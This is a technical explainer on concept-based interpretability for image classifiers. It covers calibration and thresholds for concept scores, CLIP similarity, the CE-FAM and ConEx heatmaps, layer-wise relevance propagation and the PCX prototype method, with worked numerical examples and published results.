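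Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the inputs that score 0.7 have the concept. A common calibration method is Platt scaling, which replaces s with A × s + B before applying the sigmoid and fits A and B to labelled examples that were not used to find the concept vector. To check calibration, one sorts inputs into bins by score and counts how many in each bin have the concept. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) sorted scores for bird photographs into bins of width 0.05, but counted the concepts that its own model treated as active. This shows whether two automatic estimates agree, but checking calibration requires true labels.

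### Concepts given in words

A text encoder provides a direction for "stripes" but no boundary, so the usual score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector a and the text's vector t:

cos(a, t) = (a · t) / (‖a‖ ‖t‖)

*CHOQOLATE* (2026), which builds bottleneck models on CLIP, uses the dot product of the image and text encoders' outputs. This equals their cosine similarity when both vectors have length 1.

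Unlike the signed distance, cosine similarity also depends on what else is in the picture. If (2, 0) were the text vector for "stripes", the picture at (2.5, 4) would have a similarity of 0.53, and the average picture without stripes, at (1, 1), would have 0.71. The first picture would score lower because its high second activation, which has nothing to do with stripes, turns its vector away from the concept's.

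A related weakness of real CLIP scores is that they can reflect an image's class more than the concept being scored. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a visible concept. On a set of bird photographs and a set of monuments, the two groups had almost identical average scores. CLIP gave the higher score to the image without the concept in 40–50% of comparisons, which is close to chance.

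Rescaling similarity scores doesn't show whether a concept is present. For each concept, *CHOQOLATE* subtracts the lowest similarity in the training set and divides by the range, so that scores run from 0 to 1. If similarities for "snow" run from 0.15 to 0.25, a picture with 0.22 gets 0.7. But the training picture with the highest similarity gets a 1 even if no training picture shows snow. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) also found raw similarity too general and normalises it using the mean and standard deviation of an image's similarities to a set of concepts. This shows whether "snow" fits the picture better than other words do, but "snow" can also be the better fit for a white beach.

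### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real cases. Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the concept that the detector reports, and specificity is the share of inputs without it that the detector does not report. The reader of an explanation usually wants precision, the share of positive reports that are right, which depends on sensitivity, specificity, and how common the concept is.

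Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the concept occurs in 2% of inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 200 have the concept, and the detector correctly detects it in 180 of them. Of the 9,800 without it, the detector gives a false positive for 980. Only 180 of its 1,160 positive results, or about 15.5%, are correct.

A balanced probe dataset hides this. With 50 examples that contain the concept and 50 that don't, the same detector reports 45 real cases and 5 false ones, so 90% of its reports are right. Researchers balance the dataset because a rare concept would otherwise provide too few examples to learn from. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how researchers usually collect the positive examples deliberately and sample the negative ones at random, so the proportions don't show how often the concept occurs.

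A balanced set is also too small to show whether the detector is good enough. For 90% precision at a base rate of 2%, a detector with 90% sensitivity can raise false alarms on at most about 0.2% of inputs without the concept, and confirming a rate that low takes thousands of negative examples. Even if the detector makes no mistakes on fifty negatives, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, in which case fewer than a quarter of its positive reports would be right.

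Base rates also affect calibrated probabilities. The 0.73 for the picture at (2.5, 4) assumed that half of all pictures are striped. If only 2% are, the odds before looking at the picture are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives a probability of about 5%. The picture is still more likely than a random one to be striped, but "absent" is now the better answer. The score would have to exceed 3.9 for the probability to be above one half.

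Researchers often choose the threshold that works best on labelled validation examples. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) choose a separate threshold for each concept to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. F1 also depends on the base rate, so a threshold tuned at one base rate can be a poor choice at another. For example, the detector above has an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data and 0.26 when the concept occurs in 2% of inputs.

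### From the whole picture to its parts

A concept that occupies a small part of an image can be missed when scores are averaged over the whole image. Suppose a layer divides the image into 49 positions, and the one containing a beak scores +10 while the other 48 score −1. The average is about −0.8, so a detector that averages over positions misses the beak, while one that takes the highest score detects it. *InterVLS* (2023) takes the highest score. It divides the image into segments and uses the highest cosine similarity between any segment and the concept, or zero if no similarity is positive.

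Goldberg and colleagues compared such scoring rules in transformers, giving each image patch its own score. These scores were noisy. On a dataset of materials and surfaces, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored higher than 98% of patches from pictures without it, even in the best layers. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches showing the dog scored fairly high for "person" as well as for "animal".

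Scoring an image by its highest-scoring patch was more reliable than averaging over its patches. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging and 0.69 for asking the model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, whether the concept was there. On the materials dataset, the gain over averaging was smaller, from 0.51 to 0.57. Detection usually worked best with a threshold so high that only the top 5–10% of patches belonging to the concept exceeded it.

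The maximum patch score needs a strict threshold because every patch is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 196 patches had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, 98% of pictures without the concept would be falsely flagged. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits single patches is still far too lenient for whole pictures. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning the threshold on each picture's maximum score.

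### CE-FAM: finding the region behind a concept score

One can draw the positions' scores as a heatmap for a single concept. (PCX also produces concept-specific heatmaps, but for discovered concepts.) *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) specifies concepts in words and needs no labelled examples. It averages each of the classifier's activation maps over the picture, which gives one number per channel. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the four blocks of layers together give 3,840 numbers. A small three-layer network, the translator, turns these into 512 numbers. It learns from ImageNet pictures to reproduce CLIP's vector for the same picture. The score for "fish" is the dot product of the translator's output and CLIP's text vector for "a photo of a fish".

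To find the concept's region, CE-FAM calculates how much the concept score would change if each activation map changed slightly. It averages these gradients over positions to get a weight for each map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method, does the same with the class score. Each block of layers gives its own heatmap, and CE-FAM uses the one from the block where masking channels lowers the concept score most. It masks up to 20 of the most important channels in each block, one after another, by replacing each with the block's average.

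Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the regions on Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images with outlines for objects, parts, colours and materials. Their measure, normalised region accuracy, keeps the brightest n% of the heatmap, computes its intersection over union with the outline, and repeats this for many values of n. It then rescales the result so that a random heatmap gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. A heatmap counts as a hit if it gets more than 0.5. The competitors, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, match each concept to single channels. The percentages of hits for ResNet50, using each method's first choice of heatmap, were:

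| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 29.9 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 14.7 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| WWW | 11.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

CE-FAM has the best average, but about 85% of its heatmaps miss by its own standard. It does worse than CLIP-Dissect on colours, and Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that using more adds noise. The paper's main comparison gives every method a higher score because it takes the best of four candidate heatmaps, which raises CE-FAM's average to 24.7%. But choosing the best one requires the outline, which someone explaining a new picture doesn't have.

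The results were much better when the concepts were the classes the classifier was trained to recognise, such as goldfish, which are easier to locate than parts such as fins. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, CE-FAM's hit rate with ResNet50 was 74.4%, compared with 67.4% for WWW. With a vision transformer, CE-FAM's hit rate was 78.3%, while neither competing method reached 5%.

All these figures concern concepts that are in the picture, because the measure needs an outline to compare with. They don't measure how often CE-FAM would highlight a region for an absent concept. The translator also learns to imitate CLIP, including its mistakes, and Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that CLIP tends to follow an image's most prominent features and has difficulty with finer ones. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, raised the best-of-four hit rate from 24.7% to 29.5%.

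### ConEx: combining presence with relevance

*ConEx* takes its concept vectors from automatically outlined segments and builds a heatmap directly from each one. Elisha and colleagues average the vector over positions to get one weight per channel, use these weights to sum the activation maps, and set negative values to zero. They then divide by the highest value that the average positive example reaches, and cap the result at 1. A value of 1 means the spot responds at least as strongly as the strongest spot in the average positive example. They intend this scaling to make concepts comparable. It removes the effect of the vector's length but doesn't equalise error rates, since pictures without the concept might typically reach 0.1 for one concept and 0.6 for another.

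The method next multiplies this presence map by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units. The product keeps only places where the concept seems present and the classifier's score also depends on the activations there. The method then blanks out the places where the presence map is above its mean and measures the relative drop in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept gets a weight of 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps for all the class's concepts.

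Most of the evaluation concerns this final map. One test reveals a picture's pixels in order of their brightness on the map, and a good map restores the class probability quickly. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, *ConEx* scored 59.11, against 58.03 for the best of eight pixel-based methods. In the reverse test, which removes pixels and where lower is better, it scored 8.49 against 9.53. Its map also matched the whole object's outline slightly better than the best competitor's, with an intersection over union of 0.76 against 0.75. These tests don't show whether the map for a single concept, such as "yellow beak", highlights the right part of the picture.

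A test on FunnyBirds comes closer, because its concepts are five parts fixed in advance: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The birds are synthetic, so researchers can remove a part cleanly and measure the change in the class score. The correctness score reflects how well each part's importance in the map matches the effect of removing it. *ConEx* scored highest, at 0.64, against 0.61 for the runner-up. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

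Elisha and colleagues also tested the concept vectors on new segments showing the concept. The average cosine similarity for ResNet50 was 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for three methods that discover concepts. But the test included no segments without the concept, and the stripes example shows that similarity can be 0.71 even when the concept is absent. In a study with 58 participants, people who saw a picture with one concept highlighted chose the matching explanation from five candidates 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the next best method. This measures how recognisable the explanations are, but people may recognise a concept even if the method has put it in the wrong place.

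### What a heatmap adds to a yes or no

A heatmap lets someone check a positive report without knowing anything about activation space. If the detector reports a person in the car photograph and the heatmap highlights the dog in the mirror, the error is obvious. A yes-or-no answer would not show this error, or show when the detector is right for the wrong reason, such as when it reports water in the flamingo photograph because of the bird.

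The check works less well when the highlighted region fits several concepts. A bright patch on a flamingo's legs fits "long legs", "pink" and "thin vertical lines" equally well, so its location can't confirm that the concept is named correctly. A bright patch also doesn't prove that the concept is present, because many programs scale each heatmap so that its highest value appears in the strongest colour, even when the map is pure noise. Deciding whether the concept is present still requires a threshold on the underlying score, and setting that threshold requires labelled pictures with and without the concept.

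Heatmaps also look more spatially precise than the network is. In the later layers, the activations at one position depend on a large part of the picture, so a bright spot on the bird may be a response to the water around it. In vision transformers, every patch exchanges information with every other, which is why Elisha and colleagues' *ConEx* produces no concept heatmaps for them. CE-FAM does, by treating the patches as a grid. Concepts such as "blurry" or "taken at night" describe the whole picture, so there is no correct region to compare a heatmap with.

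## How does PCX explain a single prediction?

PCX explains a prediction by comparing each neuron's relevance with the typical pattern for the class. It calculates relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which *ConEx* also uses.

### Dividing a class score among neurons

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to measure how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. LRP starts with the score of one class, say "flamingo", and treats the whole score as the relevance of the output neuron. It then passes this relevance back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed.

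If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron j has weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ. All the contributions to neuron j add up to zⱼ. The relevance that i receives from j is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and the total relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

Suppose the flamingo score is 4, and neurons A and B have relevances of 5 and −1, equal to their contributions to the score. Two neurons in the layer below, C and D, feed both of them. A's input is 4, of which 3 comes from C and 1 from D, so A passes 3.75 of its relevance to C and 1.25 to D. B's input is 2, made up of −1 from C and 3 from D, so B passes 0.5 to C and −1.5 to D. C's total relevance is therefore 4.25 and D's is −0.25, which add up to the original score of 4.

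A negative relevance means that the neuron is evidence against the class. D raises the flamingo score through A but lowers it slightly more through B, so its relevance is negative. Some of C's positive relevance comes from suppressing B.

A division of the score can preserve the total without being meaningful. For example, Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the score by the absolute size of each contribution. This rule preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, so no input can count against the class the classifier chose. They therefore define LRP by a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a neuron's relevance depends partly on which rule the researcher picks.

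PCX uses the epsilon rule, which deals with contributions that almost cancel. If one neuron contributes 5 and another −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and the basic formula splits a relevance of 1 into 500 and −499. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.25, the two shares shrink to about 19.23 and −19.19. They add up to only 0.04 instead of 1, because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. If the contributions had added up to 4, the same ε would have absorbed only about 6% of the relevance. The constants (biases) added to a neuron's input also absorb relevance, so a layer's relevances only roughly add up to the class score.

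Relevance can't directly measure the effect of a feature's absence, because a neuron with an activation of 0 gets no relevance, even if activating it would have changed the classifier's answer. Dreyer and colleagues point out that in networks that set negative activations to zero (ReLU networks), the epsilon rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying each activation by the gradient of the class score. This product estimates, from the local slope, how much the score would fall if the neuron were switched off. In very deep networks, gradients become noisy, which can make relevances from the epsilon rule noisy too.

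### From one heatmap to one per channel

Originally, LRP propagated relevance down to the pixels to produce a single heatmap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which also uses the relevances in the intermediate layers. In a convolutional network, the neurons of one channel apply the same filter at different positions, so CRP treats each channel as one concept and adds up its relevance over all positions. In descriptions of PCX, a "neuron" in a convolutional layer is one of these channels.

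To find where a channel's evidence lies in the picture, CRP repeats the backward pass but sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, so that only the chosen channel's relevance continues to the pixels. Since each step divides relevance proportionally, the heatmaps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap.

Separate heatmaps for each channel help when an ordinary heatmap mixes several features. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. The separate heatmaps showed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head and two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The "red spot" channel was also relevant at a red stripe in the tail feathers, which is easy to overlook in the ordinary heatmap.

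A heatmap doesn't show what a channel responds to in general, so researchers usually collect the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, and crop them to the region that its heatmap highlights. They call this Relevance Maximization. People then name the channel based on these reference images.

Reference images chosen by activation can suggest a different name for a channel than those chosen by relevance. In a network trained on ImageNet, several channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested white strokes in general, while the images chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters. One of the channels was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so its best name depends on the class. When Achtibat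 and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero, the network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction but had not determined it.

Activation and relevance can also give different results for a single photograph. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons and looked redundant when compared by activation. For a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, this was almost reversed.

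### From many predictions to a few prototypes

CRP can produce hundreds of relevances for one photograph, but they don't show whether a relevance of 4% for water is normal for a flamingo. PCX therefore compares them with the relevances for training images of the same class. For each training image, it computes the relevance of every channel in one layer and lists the results in a relevance vector ν. It then divides each entry by the sum of the absolute values, so that the entries are shares. In the example above, the relevances 4.25 and −0.25 become 94% and −6%.

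Each training image is now a point in a space with one dimension per channel. PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to these points, separately for each class. A Gaussian describes a cloud that is densest at its centre μ and thins out with distance. Its covariance matrix Σ records how far the cloud extends in each direction and which relevances tend to rise or fall together. A mixture adds up several such clouds,

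p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

where N is the density of a Gaussian and the weights λ add up to 1. Each component is one prototype, and Dreyer and colleagues interpret it as a prediction strategy, a typical way in which the classifier arrives at that class. Its centre is an average that need not match any real photograph, so they illustrate it with the training image closest to it.

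The researcher decides how many prototypes each class gets. In one network, a single prototype for "space shuttle" covered shuttles in all sorts of positions, while four prototypes separated them into groups such as shuttles taking off, landing and in exhibitions. Researchers can also compare prototypes across classes. The "hen" and "rooster" prototypes gave similar relevance to an "eye" concept, but red colour mattered more for the rooster and brown-grey for the hen.

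To explain a prediction, PCX computes its relevance vector ν and compares it with the mixture for the predicted class. The log-likelihood, log p(ν), measures how typical the prediction is. The component that gives ν the highest density is the closest prototype. Subtracting that prototype's centre μ from ν gives Δ = ν − μ, which shows which concepts have more relevance than usual ("overused") and which have less ("underused").

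### The flamingo in numbers

For the flamingo photograph discussed at the start, Dreyer and colleagues give the relevance of three concepts in the photograph and in its closest prototype, which represents flamingos standing in water:

| Concept | Photograph | Prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather | 4.6% | 4.3% | +0.3 |
| Red colour | 1.3% | 4.3% | −3.0 |
| Water | 4.3% | 2.3% | +2.0 |

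The drop in red can't be mainly due to other concepts gaining relevance, although that can lower a concept's percentage because the numbers are shares. For red to fall from 4.3% to 1.3% with its raw relevance unchanged, the total would have to more than triple. The share of feathers would then also have fallen to about 1.3%, unless its raw relevance had tripled too.

How unusual the differences are depends on how much each relevance normally varies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three has a standard deviation of one percentage point around the prototype and varies independently of the others. The squared distance from the prototype, with each difference measured in standard deviations, is then

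0.3² + (−3.0)² + 2.0² = 0.09 + 9 + 4 = 13.09

Only about 0.4% of points in a three-dimensional Gaussian are further from the centre than this, so the prediction would look very unusual. But flamingos range from nearly white to deep pink, so the relevance of red might normally vary by three points. Red would then contribute 1 instead of 9, and the squared distance would be 5.09. About 17% of points are further out than that, so the prediction would look fairly ordinary. Water would now be the most unusual of the three, even though the raw difference is larger for red.

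The log-likelihood also depends on the size of the cloud, because a wider cloud is spread more thinly. Giving red a standard deviation of three raises the log-likelihood by 4.0 through the smaller distance but lowers it by about 1.1 for the wider spread, a net gain of 2.9.

Correlations between concepts also change the distance. If the standard deviations are again one point, but red usually has less relevance when water has more, with a correlation of −0.5, the squared distance falls from 13.09 to 9.42, because low red and high water are a common combination. If the two usually rose together, with a correlation of +0.5, the squared distance would be 25.42. A list of overused and underused concepts doesn't include the effect of correlations, but Dreyer and colleagues show how to split the distance into terms for single concepts and terms for pairs.

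The real calculation uses all the channels in the layer, and these three concepts account for only about 10% of the photograph's relevance. The flamingo photograph's likelihood was slightly below the usual range for its class, but PCX still classed the prediction as ordinary.

### Testing the order of importance

One can test whether relevance reflects what the classifier uses by switching off the most relevant channels. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) describe two versions of this test in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. In the deletion test, they set the activations of a layer's channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and rerun the rest of the network after each step to record the change in the output. The insertion test starts with every channel at zero and restores the original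 activations in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

Suppose four channels contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a class score of 10. Deleting them in that order lowers the score by 5, then by 8, 10 and 10 in total, an average drop of 8.25. The reverse order gives drops of 0, 2, 5 and 10, an average of 4.25, and random orders average 6.25. Researchers usually report such averages as the area over or under a curve. In this example, insertion would give the same numbers as deletion, but the two can differ when channels interact, as with the flamingo that the classifier could recognise by either of two pairs of features. (A further weakness is that zeroed channels can create activations that no real photograph would produce.)

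In their PCX experiments of 2023 and 2024, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of the deletion test that takes the ranking from the prototype closest to each prediction. It was one of five criteria by which they compared prototypes built from relevances with prototypes built from activations. The other four were:

- Stability measures how similar the prototypes remain when they are computed from different subsets of the data.
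- Sparseness measures how far a prototype concentrates on a few concepts instead of giving all of them equal weight.
- Coverage uses eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, as stand-ins for eight strategies within one class. It measures how often a new image goes to the right one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.
- Outlier detection measures how well the likelihood separates images of those eight classes from images of five other classes in the same family. Guessing would score 50.

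They tested three networks on 20 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over layers. Each cell gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, and higher is better throughout:

| Criterion | Relevance (epsilon rule) | Highest activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (deletion) | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
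| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevance did better on four of the five criteria for all three networks. Activation was more stable in five of the six comparisons. This may be partly because activation prototypes spread their weight more evenly over the channels, and nearly even sets of weights tend to resemble one another.

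Relevance has a consistent but small advantage over activations on faithfulness, and the comparison lacks a random ranking as a baseline. The differences in coverage and outlier detection are much larger, but relevance may have a built-in advantage there because it is calculated from the score of a particular class, while activations are the same whichever class is being explained. The results therefore support using relevance to recognise typical predictions, but they are weaker evidence that it identifies what the classifier depends on.

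The choice of relevance method also mattered. Activation times gradient matched the epsilon rule almost exactly in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as expected for ReLU networks. In EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function, activation times gradient had a coverage of only 50.8, compared with 71.3 for the epsilon rule. Dreyer and colleagues left out the popular methods SHAP and LIME. These would need many runs of the network for each prediction, whereas LRP computes the relevances for every layer in one backward pass.

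Using more prototypes improved sparseness, coverage and outlier detection, but made the prototypes less stable. It did not significantly change the deletion score overall. It did improve the score when the test removed only the most relevant 10% of concepts, presumably because with more prototypes, one is likely to be close to the prediction being explained.

The covariances also improved outlier detection. For EfficientNet-B0, replacing the likelihood with plain distance to the same centres lowered the score from 82.8 to 77.7. K-means, a simpler clustering method that only finds centres, scored 77.6. Almost all of the mixture model's advantage over k-means therefore came from modelling how the relevances vary, which also determined whether the flamingo looked unusual.

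### Typical predictions can be wrong

A high likelihood only means that a prediction resembles the classifier's predictions on its training images. If those rely on something irrelevant, the prototype reflects it too. In the "carton" class, for example, the watermark was the most characteristic feature of the prototype, so a new photograph with the same watermark would count as typical. A person has to look at the prototype to notice the problem. PCX makes this practical because each class has only a few prototypes, however many training images it has.

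Other problems first appear as outliers. When Dreyer and colleagues described the "carton" class with a single prototype, a group of training predictions for pictures of cats sitting in cartons lay far from it. The network was using cat features to predict "carton" with high confidence. When they used eight prototypes, one of them represented these cat pictures. Whether a prediction for a cat in a carton counts as unusual or typical can therefore depend on how many prototypes the researcher chooses.

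Prototypes also exposed mistakes in ImageNet. The class "tiger cat" included tigers, and "lacewing", a class of insects, included butterflies called leopard lacewings. In the class "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), one prototype gave high relevance to uniforms and almost none to the shape of the helmet. The corresponding pictures showed soldiers whose heads had been cropped off, possibly when the images were prepared for training.

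Conversely, unusual predictions can be right. Dreyer and colleagues show four outliers in detail, and the classifier was correct about all of them:

- An ostrich stood behind a fence, and the "fence" concept had high relevance.
- An ambulance appeared in a very blurry picture, and a "blur" concept had high relevance.
- A bald eagle hung in a room as an exhibit, and the concepts for its usual surroundings and its yellow beak were missing.
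- A tiger cat slept on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. Jaguar-like features had more relevance than usual, and cat eyes had less because its eyes were closed.

The closest prototype for the sleeping cat consisted of tigers because of the mislabelled training images. Such an explanation helps show why a prediction was unusual, but a low likelihood is a reason to check the picture rather than reject the prediction.

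### Recognising pictures from outside the training data

A classifier assigns one of its classes even to a picture that shows none of them, so a bird classifier will label a photograph of a kitchen as some species of bird. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the PCX likelihood is lower for such out-of-distribution pictures than for ordinary ones, using one prototype per class and the last convolutional layer. They measured the AUC, which is the percent chance that a random ordinary picture scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and perfect detection gives 100.

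They compared PCX with three established methods. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence in its answer (its highest softmax probability). The Energy method combines all the class scores into one number, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from those typical of a class. The average AUCs over three networks and four foreign datasets were:

| Classifier trained on | PCX | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
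|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet (first 50 classes) | 99.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.3 |

PCX was clearly best for the bird classifiers, while Energy was slightly better for the other two datasets. Energy's low average on birds comes mostly from one network, EfficientNet-B0, where it averaged about 71. On the other two networks it averaged about 95 and 96, still below PCX. So PCX is competitive with methods designed for this purpose, but these results don't show that it is the best choice in general.

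Unlike an Energy score, PCX lets users investigate why it failed. In one case, an ImageNet classifier labelled a blurry picture from another dataset "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the prediction as typical. The explanation showed that a "blur" concept was highly relevant both for the picture and for one of the class's prototypes. Many training images of Windsor ties have low resolution, and the network had learned to treat blur as a sign of a tie.

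The bird result is surprising because, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge, covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 different entries. Thirty images can't determine that many numbers, and the likelihood requires inverting the matrix, which is impossible unless the software adds something to its diagonal. Using plain distance to the prototype instead gave an average of 97.1, so most of the success on birds didn't depend on the covariances. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, using covariances raised the average from 80.9 to 87.2.

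Dreyer and colleagues also leave open how to choose the number of prototypes automatically and whether single neurons are the best units to treat as concepts.

### From classification to floods and cars

PCX was limited to classifiers until March 2026, when Heydari, Said and colleagues applied it to networks that locate things in drone images of a flood (*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*). One network, PIDNet, marks the flooded pixels. It was trained on 1,321 images and correctly labelled 91% of the pixels in the validation images. The other, YOLOv6s6, draws boxes around cars. It was trained on other drone images and then on 435 images of the flood. It was much less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.571 for cars, which means about three errors (false detections or missed cars) for every two cars it correctly found.

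These networks have no single class score from which to start the backward pass. Dreyer and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2022. For a box, the backward pass starts from the class score of that box alone. For a marked area, it starts with a relevance of 1 at every pixel that the network assigns to the class and 0 everywhere else. Heydari and colleagues then follow the same steps as for a classifier.

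PIDNet also needed a new propagation rule, because parts of it multiply one signal by another instead of adding them. The second signal acts as a gate, letting through between 0% and 100% of the first. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal that passes through and none to the gate. This preserves the total relevance, but the explanation can miss features that control the gate. For example, a signal of 4 and a half-open gate give an output of 2. A feature that closed the gate would reduce the output to 0, but it would still get no relevance through the gate.

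Four prototypes divided the detector's car predictions into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training examples, and its relevance pattern was nearly opposite to the average for all cars (cosine similarity −0.98). Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection belongs to this group. The ten flood prototypes included long, narrow floods, wide flooded plains and small floods in streets.

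They describe the car concepts as vehicle parts of particular colours, but took these prototypes from the network's first layer, where each neuron receives input from only a few pixels and can hardly recognise a car part. It more likely responds to a colour or an edge that later layers use to detect cars.

Heydari and colleagues tested the relevances by running deletion and insertion on 100 validation examples, using the last four convolutional layers of PIDNet and every eighth layer of the car detector. The epsilon rule, plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best, while ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random. In the earlier PCX experiments, ranking by activation had performed much closer to ranking by relevance on the deletion test. Part of the reason may be that the flood images contain many objects, so a channel can be highly active because of a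 house or tree unrelated to the car in the box, whereas ImageNet pictures mostly show one main object. The tests don't establish which LRP rule is best. Heydari and colleagues note that a rule that keeps only positive contributions has done better than the epsilon rule in studies that compared heatmaps with the true location of objects.

The researchers illustrate a single explanation with a case where the car detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car. The most relevant concept was one they had named "white vehicle side windows". It was much more relevant here than in the closest prototype, and PCX labelled the prediction an outlier.

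The explanation may well correctly identify what the detector used, since a pale roof window could easily activate the same channel as the side window of a white car. But there was no vehicle at that spot, so anyone who took the high relevance of the "vehicle window" feature as evidence of a vehicle window would have repeated the detector's mistake.

It is also a single example. Heydari and colleagues, who call their work a pilot study, do not report how many of the detector's false car detections PCX labels as outliers, or how many of the correct ones. The detector makes so many errors that both rates could be measured on the validation images.

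## Can PCX report concepts that people defined in advance?

PCX, as published, cannot report concepts that people defined in advance. When it lists "water" among the concepts behind a flamingo prediction, the score is for a channel that someone named "water" after looking at its reference images. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated prototypes on five criteria, none of which tests whether such names are accurate. A researcher who wants to use a concept of water defined by labelled photographs can either look for channels that match it or replace the channels with concept vectors. Matching changes only the names in an explanation, while replacing the channels also changes the scores.

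### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Network Dissection takes its concepts from Broden, the collection of outlined images that Kuroki and Yamasaki used to test CE-FAM. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, describe the steps for one channel:

1. Run the images through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
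2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, take the images in which people outlined it and compute the intersection over union of the marked and outlined areas. The channel gets the concept with the largest overlap, provided the overlap exceeds 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked and outlined areas are equally large, less than 8% of each has to overlap. But a much higher threshold would exclude large concepts, because a channel marks only about 0.5% of the total area. If sky fills 10% of the total area, even a channel that marks only sky scores at most 0.05.

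Chormai and colleagues ran the procedure on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which the PCX experiments also used. The layer's 512 channels matched 96 concepts: 31 objects, 24 object parts, 24 textures, 11 scenes, 5 materials and 1 colour. An explanation of a flamingo using these concepts could therefore include at most one colour, and that colour might not be red.

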